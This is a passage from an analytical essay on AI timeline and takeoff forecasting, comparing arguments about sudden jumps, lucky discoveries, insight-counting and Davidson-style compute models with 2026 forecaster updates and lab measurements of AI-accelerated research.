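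Yudkowsky objects that having most of the technology doesn't give you most of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier machines didn't fly 80% as well as the one that worked. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows explosively if it produces 1.001, though the two reactors might look identical. He says there is nearly always an earlier, worse version, but it may come only hours or weeks before the successful one and have almost no effect on the world.

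Yudkowsky also thinks that progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden on the measure people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognizable. Regulation could also keep people from seeing gradual progress. Yudkowsky has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because the cars need government approval.

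These examples show that jumps are possible. Christiano doesn't deny this, but he thinks they happen mostly where few people were trying. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook earlier Go programs very quickly, Christiano answered that Go had gone from a hobby for individual programmers to a project for a large laboratory. Nobody could increase effort that sharply in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars.

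Events since then have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. In 2021 he expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve slightly, and to have a big effect on programming well before anything more dramatic happened. In February 2026 Amodei reported a modest but growing speedup from coding models at Anthropic, which fits this well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented at length on *Foom & Doom 1*, counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, but thinks it shifts the odds by only a factor of about two. Someone who had been 90% sure of a sudden takeoff would now be about 82% sure, because odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 2.

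The update is small because nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. It shows that they improve gradually, which Byrnes accepts. Investment also works best on problems that people know how to spend money on. People can't invest billions in an idea that nobody has had yet, but they can once it works a little, so the chance of a sudden jump depends a lot on how long a new paradigm would stay at that stage.

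### Would a new paradigm start out poor?

Greenblatt expects a newly discovered method to work poorly for a while. The first version would probably be inefficient, so researchers would need a big cluster of chips to get anything useful from it. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, though the earlier system would need far more hardware. Labs could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

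Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would prevent gradual progress. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, but getting from the basic idea to today's models took years of research. AlphaZero also supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, because Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to far above the best one takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

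In his calculation, this climb covers 5.5 standard deviations of human ability (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). For AI systems that match the best people, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the climb would take about 40,000 times more computation. If the algorithm runs on one gaming card, a large lab could supply that increase because it has far more than 40,000 chips, but a small team in a basement could not.

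Byrnes asks people who expect a slow climb what would let the new AI do impressive work but stop it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that would. Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same things, and researchers would have to bring that down.

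How long that takes depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which Byrnes looks at this question, cites estimates that language models' algorithms become three or four times more efficient each year. At those rates, a 1,000-fold improvement takes

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years, or log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years

That would be far too slow for Byrnes's two years. He replies that people exaggerate the long series of improvements to language models, and that the real improvements come from features of those models that his algorithm wouldn't share, especially their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation. He also expects researchers to do the easy work on efficiency early, while the algorithm is still running toy problems and nobody else is paying attention. This is plausible, since a researcher who has to wait a year for each result has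 a strong reason to make the algorithm faster. But it is hard to do that before knowing which parts of the algorithm matter.

Another commenter suggests that the brain might rely on something like 20 separate innovations, each of which makes an AI somewhat smarter. The first few might produce an AI that is very expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled person, and the rest could take a long time. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the pieces wouldn't do anything that language models can't, so it wouldn't be impressive. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the important piece, and that AI labs already know about most of the others.

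They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks engineers would find some way to feed human text to an early version of the new AI to make it useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this could do harm. A person who hears something she doesn't understand says "huh?" and tries to make sense of it. If something in her brain made her repeat it instead, she would probably learn less.

Neither of them can show how an undiscovered algorithm would behave, but it would help to know how much the algorithm will have in common with language models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The more the new AI shares with current systems, the easier it should be to build something halfway between them, which makes a weaker precursor more likely. But shared technology would also let the new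 AI use existing data centers immediately, so if a jump did happen, it could be larger.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team builds superintelligence before a larger group builds powerful AI, using less computing power than 32 high-end Nvidia chips and going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. His estimate sets aside cases in which other groups deliberately hold back. He gives roughly a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance delivers at least two years' worth of AI progress. A person can therefore reject Byrnes's scenario and still take sudden jumps seriously.

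### Why distance alone doesn't imply a jump

Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than today's systems have, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If a single idea supplied the whole factor at once, AI would jump four years ahead of its trend. If 100 ideas supplied it instead, each would make AI about 10% more efficient, which is worth about two weeks of ordinary progress. AGI is equally far away in both cases, but only the single idea would cause a noticeable jump.

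A greater distance to AGI doesn't by itself make each step larger. If AGI needed 100 million times more effective compute, and 200 ideas of the same size supplied it, progress would take twice as long, but each idea would still contribute two weeks' worth. Even the single idea that provides a 10,000-fold gain falls short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" discontinuity. In a field that grows tenfold a year, that would take a ten-billion-fold gain.

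A sudden jump therefore requires that only a few steps remain and that at least one of them is very large. Even that isn't enough if the new idea needs a lot of work before anyone can use it, as the transformer did, or if it works immediately but is only slightly better than what it replaces, like a new audio player.

Byrnes's forecast requires one main idea, at most 30 person-years of further work, and no intermediate version good enough to matter. An extremely simple core would make each of these conditions more likely, so the chance that all three hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. But none of them follows from the belief that AGI is far away. Someone who thinks twenty hard problems remain should probably expect a longer wait than someone who thinks only one remains, but has less reason to expect a jump at the end.

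## How likely is a lucky discovery that ends the search early?

A lucky discovery could bring AGI early and without warning, because a missing idea, unlike a new data center, can't be observed until somebody has it, and often goes unnoticed for some time afterwards. How likely this is depends on how much of the remaining search is a matter of luck and how many discoveries AGI still requires.

### The trouble with aiming at a distant goal

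The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think that many great discoveries come to people who weren't looking for them. According to Matuschak's notes on their book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, goals work well only when they are one "stepping stone" away. At that distance, you can try things and keep whatever brings you closer. Beyond it, the steps in between may look nothing like the goal, so people who keep only what resembles the goal will throw away things they need. For example, engineers built early electronic computers from vacuum tubes, which came out of research on electricity and radio waves. Someone who had set out to build a computer a thousand years ago probably wouldn't have started with that research.

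If this holds for AGI, and AGI is several steps away, labs that aim straight at it could reach a dead end while people elsewhere find the missing pieces. Forecasters who only watch those labs' progress would miss those discoveries.

The two men have experiments to support the idea. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, bred small neural networks to steer simulated robots through a maze. In one version, the program selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. In the other, which they call *novelty search*, it ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere new. The novelty score is the average distance *d* from a robot's finishing point to its *k* nearest neighbors among the other robots' finishing points, past and present:

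novelty = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*k*</sub>) ÷ *k*

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the exit. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting them at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40.

Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) report that its robots walked 4.04 meters on average, against 2.88 for robots selected for distance. A program that rewards distance may first reward robots for falling as far forward as they can, which has little to do with walking. Novelty search runs out of new ways to fall, and after that a robot has to stay upright to do anything different.

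The other evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked a picture, the site showed slightly altered versions of it, and the user chose which of those to breed next. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users bred almost 10,000 images in seven years, including a skull, a butterfly and a teapot. The ancestors of the best images almost never looked like the final picture. When the researchers made a program breed toward one of these pictures, the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. Stanley says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130* that this approach worked only for the very simplest images.

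### Does the lesson carry over to AGI?

Novelty search did well partly because the maze had walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander into empty space and keep finishing in new places without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, and selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. The space of possible AI algorithms is probably more like the maze with missing walls, since there are endless ways to write a new program that does nothing useful.

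Lehman and Stanley also tested both methods on 360 random mazes. Novelty search solved the most, but no method reliably solved mazes whose shortest route was longer than about 80 steps. They take this as tentative evidence that beyond some level of difficulty, trying to reach a specific goal from a random start may be futile. Exploration is good at finding something interesting, but AGI is a fairly specific goal, so their results are a better argument against confident plans than for an early lucky discovery.

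Aiming at the goal sometimes works better. In *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020), a simple goal-driven search beat a mixture of goal-driven and novelty search over ten rounds of evolution. A commenter on a book review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggests that a search with a better estimate of the distance to the exit would solve the maze efficiently. AI labs are in a better position than the robots in the maze, because they have many measures of progress and can replace the ones that mislead them. By pursuing those measures, they got from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra in under eight years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambitious goals mostly lead to dead ends.

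Rutt, the show's host, also objected that vacuum tubes weren't the only way to a computer, because people had built computing machines from gears and electrical relays too. Stanley agreed that a hard problem has many solutions but thought almost every route would be counterintuitive. That seems right, but if there are many routes, researchers need less luck to find one.

Picbreeder's users weren't choosing blindly either. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) credits people with an unusual ability to spot a promising picture before they know where it leads. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, go further and argue that people stumble on useful things "along paths carved by understanding, not by chance". If so, a lucky discovery in AI is more likely to come from someone who already knows the field well,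 and who probably has competitors who know it too.

### Two findings that nobody planned

Stanley got the idea for novelty search by accident. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), he was breeding pictures on a website, starting from an alien face, when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a car. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he told UCF, his university at the time. He hadn't expected the site to contain a car, and he could start from the alien only because another user had bred it. The accident led to an algorithm that is useful for some kinds of problem, but it took years of further work to show which kinds.

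The second case is an early language model that, as Amodei remembers, learned to do rough linear regression without special training. The general direction was easier to foresee, since his 2017 list already included broad training data. It also took years of scaling before this kind of ability was very useful.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a much larger effect on the pace of AI, but it depended less on luck, since it was also on Amodei's list and labs worked on it deliberately. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people remember accidents that make good stories. Still, neither of the unplanned findings came close to ending the search on its own.

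### One insight or ten

One missing idea leaves much more room for an early arrival than five do, even if the average wait is the same. An illustrative example with ten insights and invented numbers also shows what years without success should teach us. Insights arrive at random, and the average wait for AGI is 20 years. If AGI needs one insight, the chance of having it within *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>

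which is 22% for five years. Now suppose AGI needs ten insights in a row, at two years each on average. Five years would bring 2.5 of them on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is only about 0.03%.

Next, suppose ten years pass without AGI, and that is all we know.

| | One insight | Ten insights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within five years, at the start | 22% | 0.03% |
| Chance of still having no AGI after ten years | 61% | 97% |
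| Chance of AGI in the next five years, if ten have passed without it | 22% | 20% |
| Average wait from then on | 20 years | About 10 years |

If only one insight is needed, ten years of searching without finding it bring researchers no closer, and it is as likely to come in the next year as it was in the first. If ten are needed, researchers have probably found about half of them by then, so the chance of finding the rest within five years has risen from almost nothing at the start to 20%. An observer who could count the insights found so far could forecast more accurately. The chance would be 11% if researchers had found exactly five, and 92% if they had found nine.

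If someone initially thinks that AGI is equally likely to need one more insight or ten, ten years without AGI should lower their probability that only one was missing from 50% to 39%, because such a long failure is less likely in that case. But their probability of AGI in the next five years should rise from 11% to 21%, because if ten insights were missing, many of them have now been found.

All this assumes that we know how hard insights are to find, and we don't. In the one-insight case, suppose the average wait is equally likely to be 10 years or 30. After ten years without success, the 30-year figure looks more plausible, and the expected remaining wait grows from 20 years to about 23. So someone who thinks a single idea is missing should become a little more pessimistic after such a failure, while someone who thinks ten are missing should mostly look at what researchers found in the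 meantime.

Luck also helps less when more insights are still needed. If one of ten insights turns up immediately by accident, AGI comes two years sooner on average, whereas the same accident ends the search if only one insight is needed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing pieces. If these are six equal steps that together take the same 20 years on average, the chance of finishing them all within five years is about 0.4%.

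### Counting the insights so far

The Median Group built a model that estimates how many insights are left from the number people have already had. In 2018 the group published a list of the insights behind current AI. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list starts in Han dynasty China, roughly two thousand years ago. Whoever had that first insight was not trying to build AI, which fits Stanley and Lehman's view.

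According to Epoch AI's review of several forecasting models, this model counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then estimates what share of the necessary insights people have already found. The estimate can be a range of guesses with a probability for each, or a Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for a very large number of missing insights. The model extends the line until the count reaches the total number of insights needed.

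Suppose the list has 100 insights so far and grows by one a year (these numbers are also invented). If you think people have found 95% of what AGI needs, about five insights are missing and AGI is five years away. At 80% it is 25 years away, and at 50% it is 100. This is the same as Hanson's formula, with a list of discoveries in place of an expert's impression of progress. Because the insights arrive at a steady rate, AGI comes early only if we were already nearly finished without realizing it.

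In Epoch AI's review, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave it only 3% of the total weight among five models. They note that the straight line could be too optimistic if people found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if a growing number of researchers finds them faster. The user's guess about the share seems like the bigger problem, because it determines nearly all of the result and there is no way to infer the length of the complete list from past discoveries.

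### Treating every year as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what a person should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since heard only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. This lets him avoid guessing how much of the way AI has come. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

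His starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of another 16 in a row is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 = 65/82 ≈ 79%

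which leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the researchers who met in 1956 should then have been 91% sure of AGI within a decade. He looks instead at how often ambitious research goals and transformative technologies have succeeded, and settles on a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300 as the central value, the rule becomes

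chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (300 + years of failure)

After 64 years without AGI, the chance of reaching it in a given year has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Over the 16 years to 2036, that adds up to about 4%. Decades of failure are weak evidence here, because someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 already expected them.

A year may also be the wrong unit for a trial. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, and to 15% if trials depend on the computation behind the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so more trials would fit into the same years. Davidson combined the three versions, gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1 to 18%. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

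He also tried a version in which AGI needs ten steps in order. Success is much less likely in the early decades, but after about 50 years of effort its yearly chance rises above that of the one-step version. As in the ten-insight example, this happens because the model allows for nine of the steps to be done by then.

The 8% estimate dates from 2021 and deliberately leaves out what AI can do. Epoch AI listed this as a weakness in 2022, and thought it made the near-term chances too high, since AI was then so far from AGI. It now looks as if the omission made them too low. Davidson's later compute-based model, which did use such evidence, had a median of 2043, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even that "now feels on the late side". His 2021 method shouldn't be anyone's whole forecast, but it is still useful for estimating the chance of a surprise from outside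 the current approach, where there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Are there cheap secrets?

Christiano and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued about whether such a surprise could come from a small group. They used the word "secret" for important information that few or no people have and that gives its owner an edge. Christiano thought that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He also thought that valuable problems attract more people, and that the more people have searched an area, the more confident you can be that any big improvement will take a lot of work. He thought many people knew roughly where the Wright brothers' secret was but didn't bother to look, because the first airplanes were worth so little.

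Bensinger agreed that history doesn't look like a game full of cheat codes, but he didn't accept this as strong evidence about AGI, because how hard a thing is to build depends on facts about that thing. Even in an efficient market, prices can fail to reflect a fact nobody has discovered. If physics had made nuclear weapons easy, he said, one person might have built the first one, just as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He compared Christiano's reasoning to standing in a bookstore and worrying that it won't have your book because most stores don't sell books. We already know that general intelligence can have enormous effects, since humans have it.

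The best answer to this came from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. He argued that if new facts in dozens of other fields almost never have an immediate impact, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and we should expect that reason to apply to AI too. He started from a probability of about 5% and saw nothing special about AI that should change it much. He might have changed it if he had thought, as he believed Yudkowsky did, that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do.

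Bensinger and Christiano were partly addressing different questions. Bensinger was defending the claim that a lucky discovery could lead to AGI early, while Christiano was mostly saying how often people make such discoveries. Bensinger said he would be puzzled by someone who used the field's efficiency to put the probability of AGI out of the blue at 5%, but not by someone who put the probability of a world more like Yudkowsky's at 25%. That difference is large, but at either probability, a lucky discovery isn't the most likely way to AGI.

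Bensinger's example was a niche part of machine learning that "could crack open AGI in 2026" and show that GPT-3 had been on a very different path. It is now December 2026, and the strongest systems still come from large companies and descend from models like GPT-3. This is only weak evidence for Christiano's view, because even someone who gave a lucky discovery a 2% chance each year would have expected none by now.

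### Do AI agents make luck more common?

AI agents can run many more experiments than people can, and every experiment is another chance to find something by accident. The table below uses the same illustrative example to show the chance of AGI within five years if insights arrive faster. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by about 20%.

| Rate of finding insights | One insight | Ten insights |
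|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22% | 0.03% |
| 20% faster | 26% | 0.1% |
| Twice as fast | 39% | 3% |
| Ten times as fast | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At ten times the speed, both searches take two years on average, but the ten-insight search is the safer bet because it is less likely to take much longer than that.

Ten times as many experiments won't bring ten times as many insights if the experiments are all alike. Thousands of copies of one model may tend to try and overlook the same things. Labs also mostly train their agents to raise a score, which is the kind of search that got stuck in Lehman and Stanley's maze. A lab could tell some of its agents to look for anything surprising instead, but then a person or another agent would have to notice which surprises matter.

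Noticing a lucky discovery may be harder than producing it. Many people could have bred the alien face without seeing a car in it. In January 2026, Budd and Scarfe argued that AI can often recognize a good solution but produces mediocre ones when it has to start from scratch, and that people have much better taste. The claim about starting from scratch looks out of date now that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture using a completely new construction. The proof is weaker evidence about taste, because people had chosen the problem long before.

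The same is true of most of the evidence from 2026. OpenAI's model answered only about 9% of the open mathematics problems in its October release, but a person wouldn't have had time to try thousands of problems. So making many quick attempts clearly works when someone has already written down the question and there is a way to check the answer. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis also started from a famous question, and Alpöge chose the direction. Both searches were aimed very effectively. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents find something important that they weren't looking for. A lab could find out fairly easily by recording its agents' unexpected results and checking a year later which ones had proved important.

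## Does a greater remaining distance make the transition slower or faster?

If no single discovery is missing, the remaining distance to AGI is a matter of effective compute, and a greater distance should take longer to cover. But AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up that research, so the length of the transition depends on when this help begins and how quickly it grows. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is the best-known attempt to quantify this.

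### Davidson's gap

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that training AGI would take about 10<sup>36</sup> operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take about 10<sup>32</sup>. The difference is his gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. His evidence was weak and pointed in different directions:

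- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolated very boldly, a brain ten times bigger would bring 120 more, which suggests a gap of only one or two.
- Some tasks may require training on problems that take months instead of seconds. That would put the gap above five.
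- Companies often have to reorganize a job before AI can do any of it. AI good enough to be worth that trouble may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which suggests a smaller gap.

The effective compute in the largest training run grows as algorithms improve, chips do more per dollar, and companies spend more. Davidson estimated that human effort alone would add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and about 0.4 once companies could no longer devote a growing share of the world's chips to a single run. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 8 years.

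Davidson then added AI's help with software research, chip design and the economy that pays for them. If AI does half the tasks in a lab, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output. Because AI is easy to copy, it can also do far more of its half, and he thought the total gain could be as much as eightfold. In a more careful version of his model, the transition took about 12 years without this help and about 5 with it. When he ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was about 3 years.

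Astral Codex Ten compares the transition to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and still terrifying. Davidson kept his median estimate of the transition's length at 3 years after allowing for what his model left out, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

These numbers are now out of date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (late 2025) noted that computation and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected. His model gave AGI around 2040 with its original settings, and in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

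### When a wider gap takes longer

Much depends on how AI's help grows. In a simple example with three versions, growth starts at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. In the first version, the growth rate stays constant. In the second, it doubles each time AI crosses another quarter of the gap, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years. In the third, it doubles with every order of magnitude, however wide the gap is.

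| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Constant growth | Doubles every quarter of the gap | Doubles every order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 1.9 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 8 | 16 years | 7.5 years | 4 years |

If growth is constant, doubling the gap doubles the time it takes to cross. The same is true if AI's help depends on the share of tasks it can do, because a wider gap spreads those tasks out. Davidson's model is closest to this second case. But if each order of magnitude makes AI a much better researcher, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to eight adds only about three months.

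A wider gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI can also bring AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is eight orders of magnitude away, and growth is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks and 1 a year after that. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% milestone after 12 years and the transition takes 2. If the gap is six, AI reaches the milestone after 4 years and the transition takes 6. The wider gap makes the transition three times as long, but AGI arrives after 10 years instead of 14 because AI starts helping much earlier. Davidson found the same trade-off in his model when he held the requirements for AGI fixed.

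### What a later start changes

AGI could also be further away because it needs more computation. When Davidson lowered his median requirement from about 10<sup>36</sup> operations to about 10<sup>31</sup>, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median transition shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI needs less computation, the gap between what is needed to start the transition and to finish it can't be very wide. Companies will also still be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs when the transition begins, so they can cross much of the gap by using more of them. If AGI comes late, they will probably have increased that share already.

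The opposite effect comes from the hardware that has accumulated by then. A lab can use the chips that trained an AGI to run copies of it. Davidson guessed that each copy would need 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. If the training run lasts about four months, or 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, then

number of copies = 10<sup>36</sup> ÷ (10<sup>7</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup>) = 10<sup>13</sup>

That is ten trillion copies, roughly Davidson's own estimate. If training took only 10<sup>28</sup> operations and each copy needed the same compute to run, there would be 100,000 copies. Davidson warned that if AGI needed even less training compute, labs might not have enough copies to speed up research much.

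Most of those copies would come after AGI, but the gap concerns the time before it. A greater distance could therefore slow the approach to AGI and speed up the step from AGI to superintelligence, which Davidson expected to take less than a year.

### The condition for acceleration

Once AI does all the research, software can improve even if a lab gets no more chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Then

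length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2

The numerator is how much more research the next doubling needs, and the 2 is how much faster the lab now works. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson estimated *r* at 1.25, but he relied on an estimate of past research spending that he called "shaky".

He also thought the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. If it takes exactly a month, the formula gives the following times. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

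| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months | 11.6 years |

Progress continues even when returns fall below 1. With *r* at 0.8, the lab still gets its thousandfold gain in about two years, which most people would call fast. After that, the doublings become so slow that the lab depends mainly on getting more chips. With *r* at 1.25, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within eight months, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration.

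This calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers make twice as much progress, but researchers may have to wait for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, doubling the researchers while the computation for experiments stays fixed makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1.8, which is well above Davidson's 1.25. More efficient software also reduces the computation some experiments need, so the real threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8.

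### The AI Futures Model

Labs can get around a shortage of experiments by choosing better ones. *Research taste* is skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It is central to the December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The model has three stages:

1. AI becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire coding staff.
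2. It becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, with research taste as good as the best person's, and human researchers become obsolete.
3. It improves itself up to superintelligence, and eventually to the limits of intelligence.

The model measures the remaining distance as the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows that number, so the forecasters inferred it from tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extended the trend in task length and guessed how long the tasks would have to be for full automation. Kokotajlo expected the trend to steepen. When he assumed a steady exponential instead, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034.

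In the last stage, the model compares how quickly ideas get harder to find with how quickly AI's taste improves. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving, though the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. AI 2027 had assumed that each would be about 30% shorter.

In this model, takeoffs that start early are usually fast, partly because the forecasters built in a link between progress in coding and progress in taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He partly thought that a late takeoff should be "extremely fast", because so much computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed would waste most of it.

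### The forecasters' changing dates

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. After news articles discussed the change, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected some misunderstandings. The forecasters' own views had moved less than their models. The old model predicted a slightly more demanding milestone for December 2028, but Lifland's own median had been 2030. In December 2025 he put the Automated Coder in mid-2032.

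The dates soon moved back toward the present. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported a similar change for Lifland. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, but his December post gave a starting date a few months later.

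In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added another way to measure the distance, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers were working twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean working 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so

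5 × log<sub>2</sub> 19 ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027, but people who build AI may overestimate how much it helps them. The AI Futures Project also began to count the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

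In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest forecast, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

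That is a big change to base mainly on one uncertain number. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. In an earlier comparison, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. According to the November post, the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true, because the earlier comparison covered many measures and the November one covers only AI's effect on research.

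### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes the use of AI inside one lab. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025.

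None of these figures measures how fast the whole lab is progressing. An agent's day isn't necessarily as productive as a person's, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI may not be the main reason they ran more experiments. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics suggest, because the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck. For example, if half of a project becomes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole project gets only 1.8 times faster.

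Agents used very few of their tokens on high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

### What TasteVal measured

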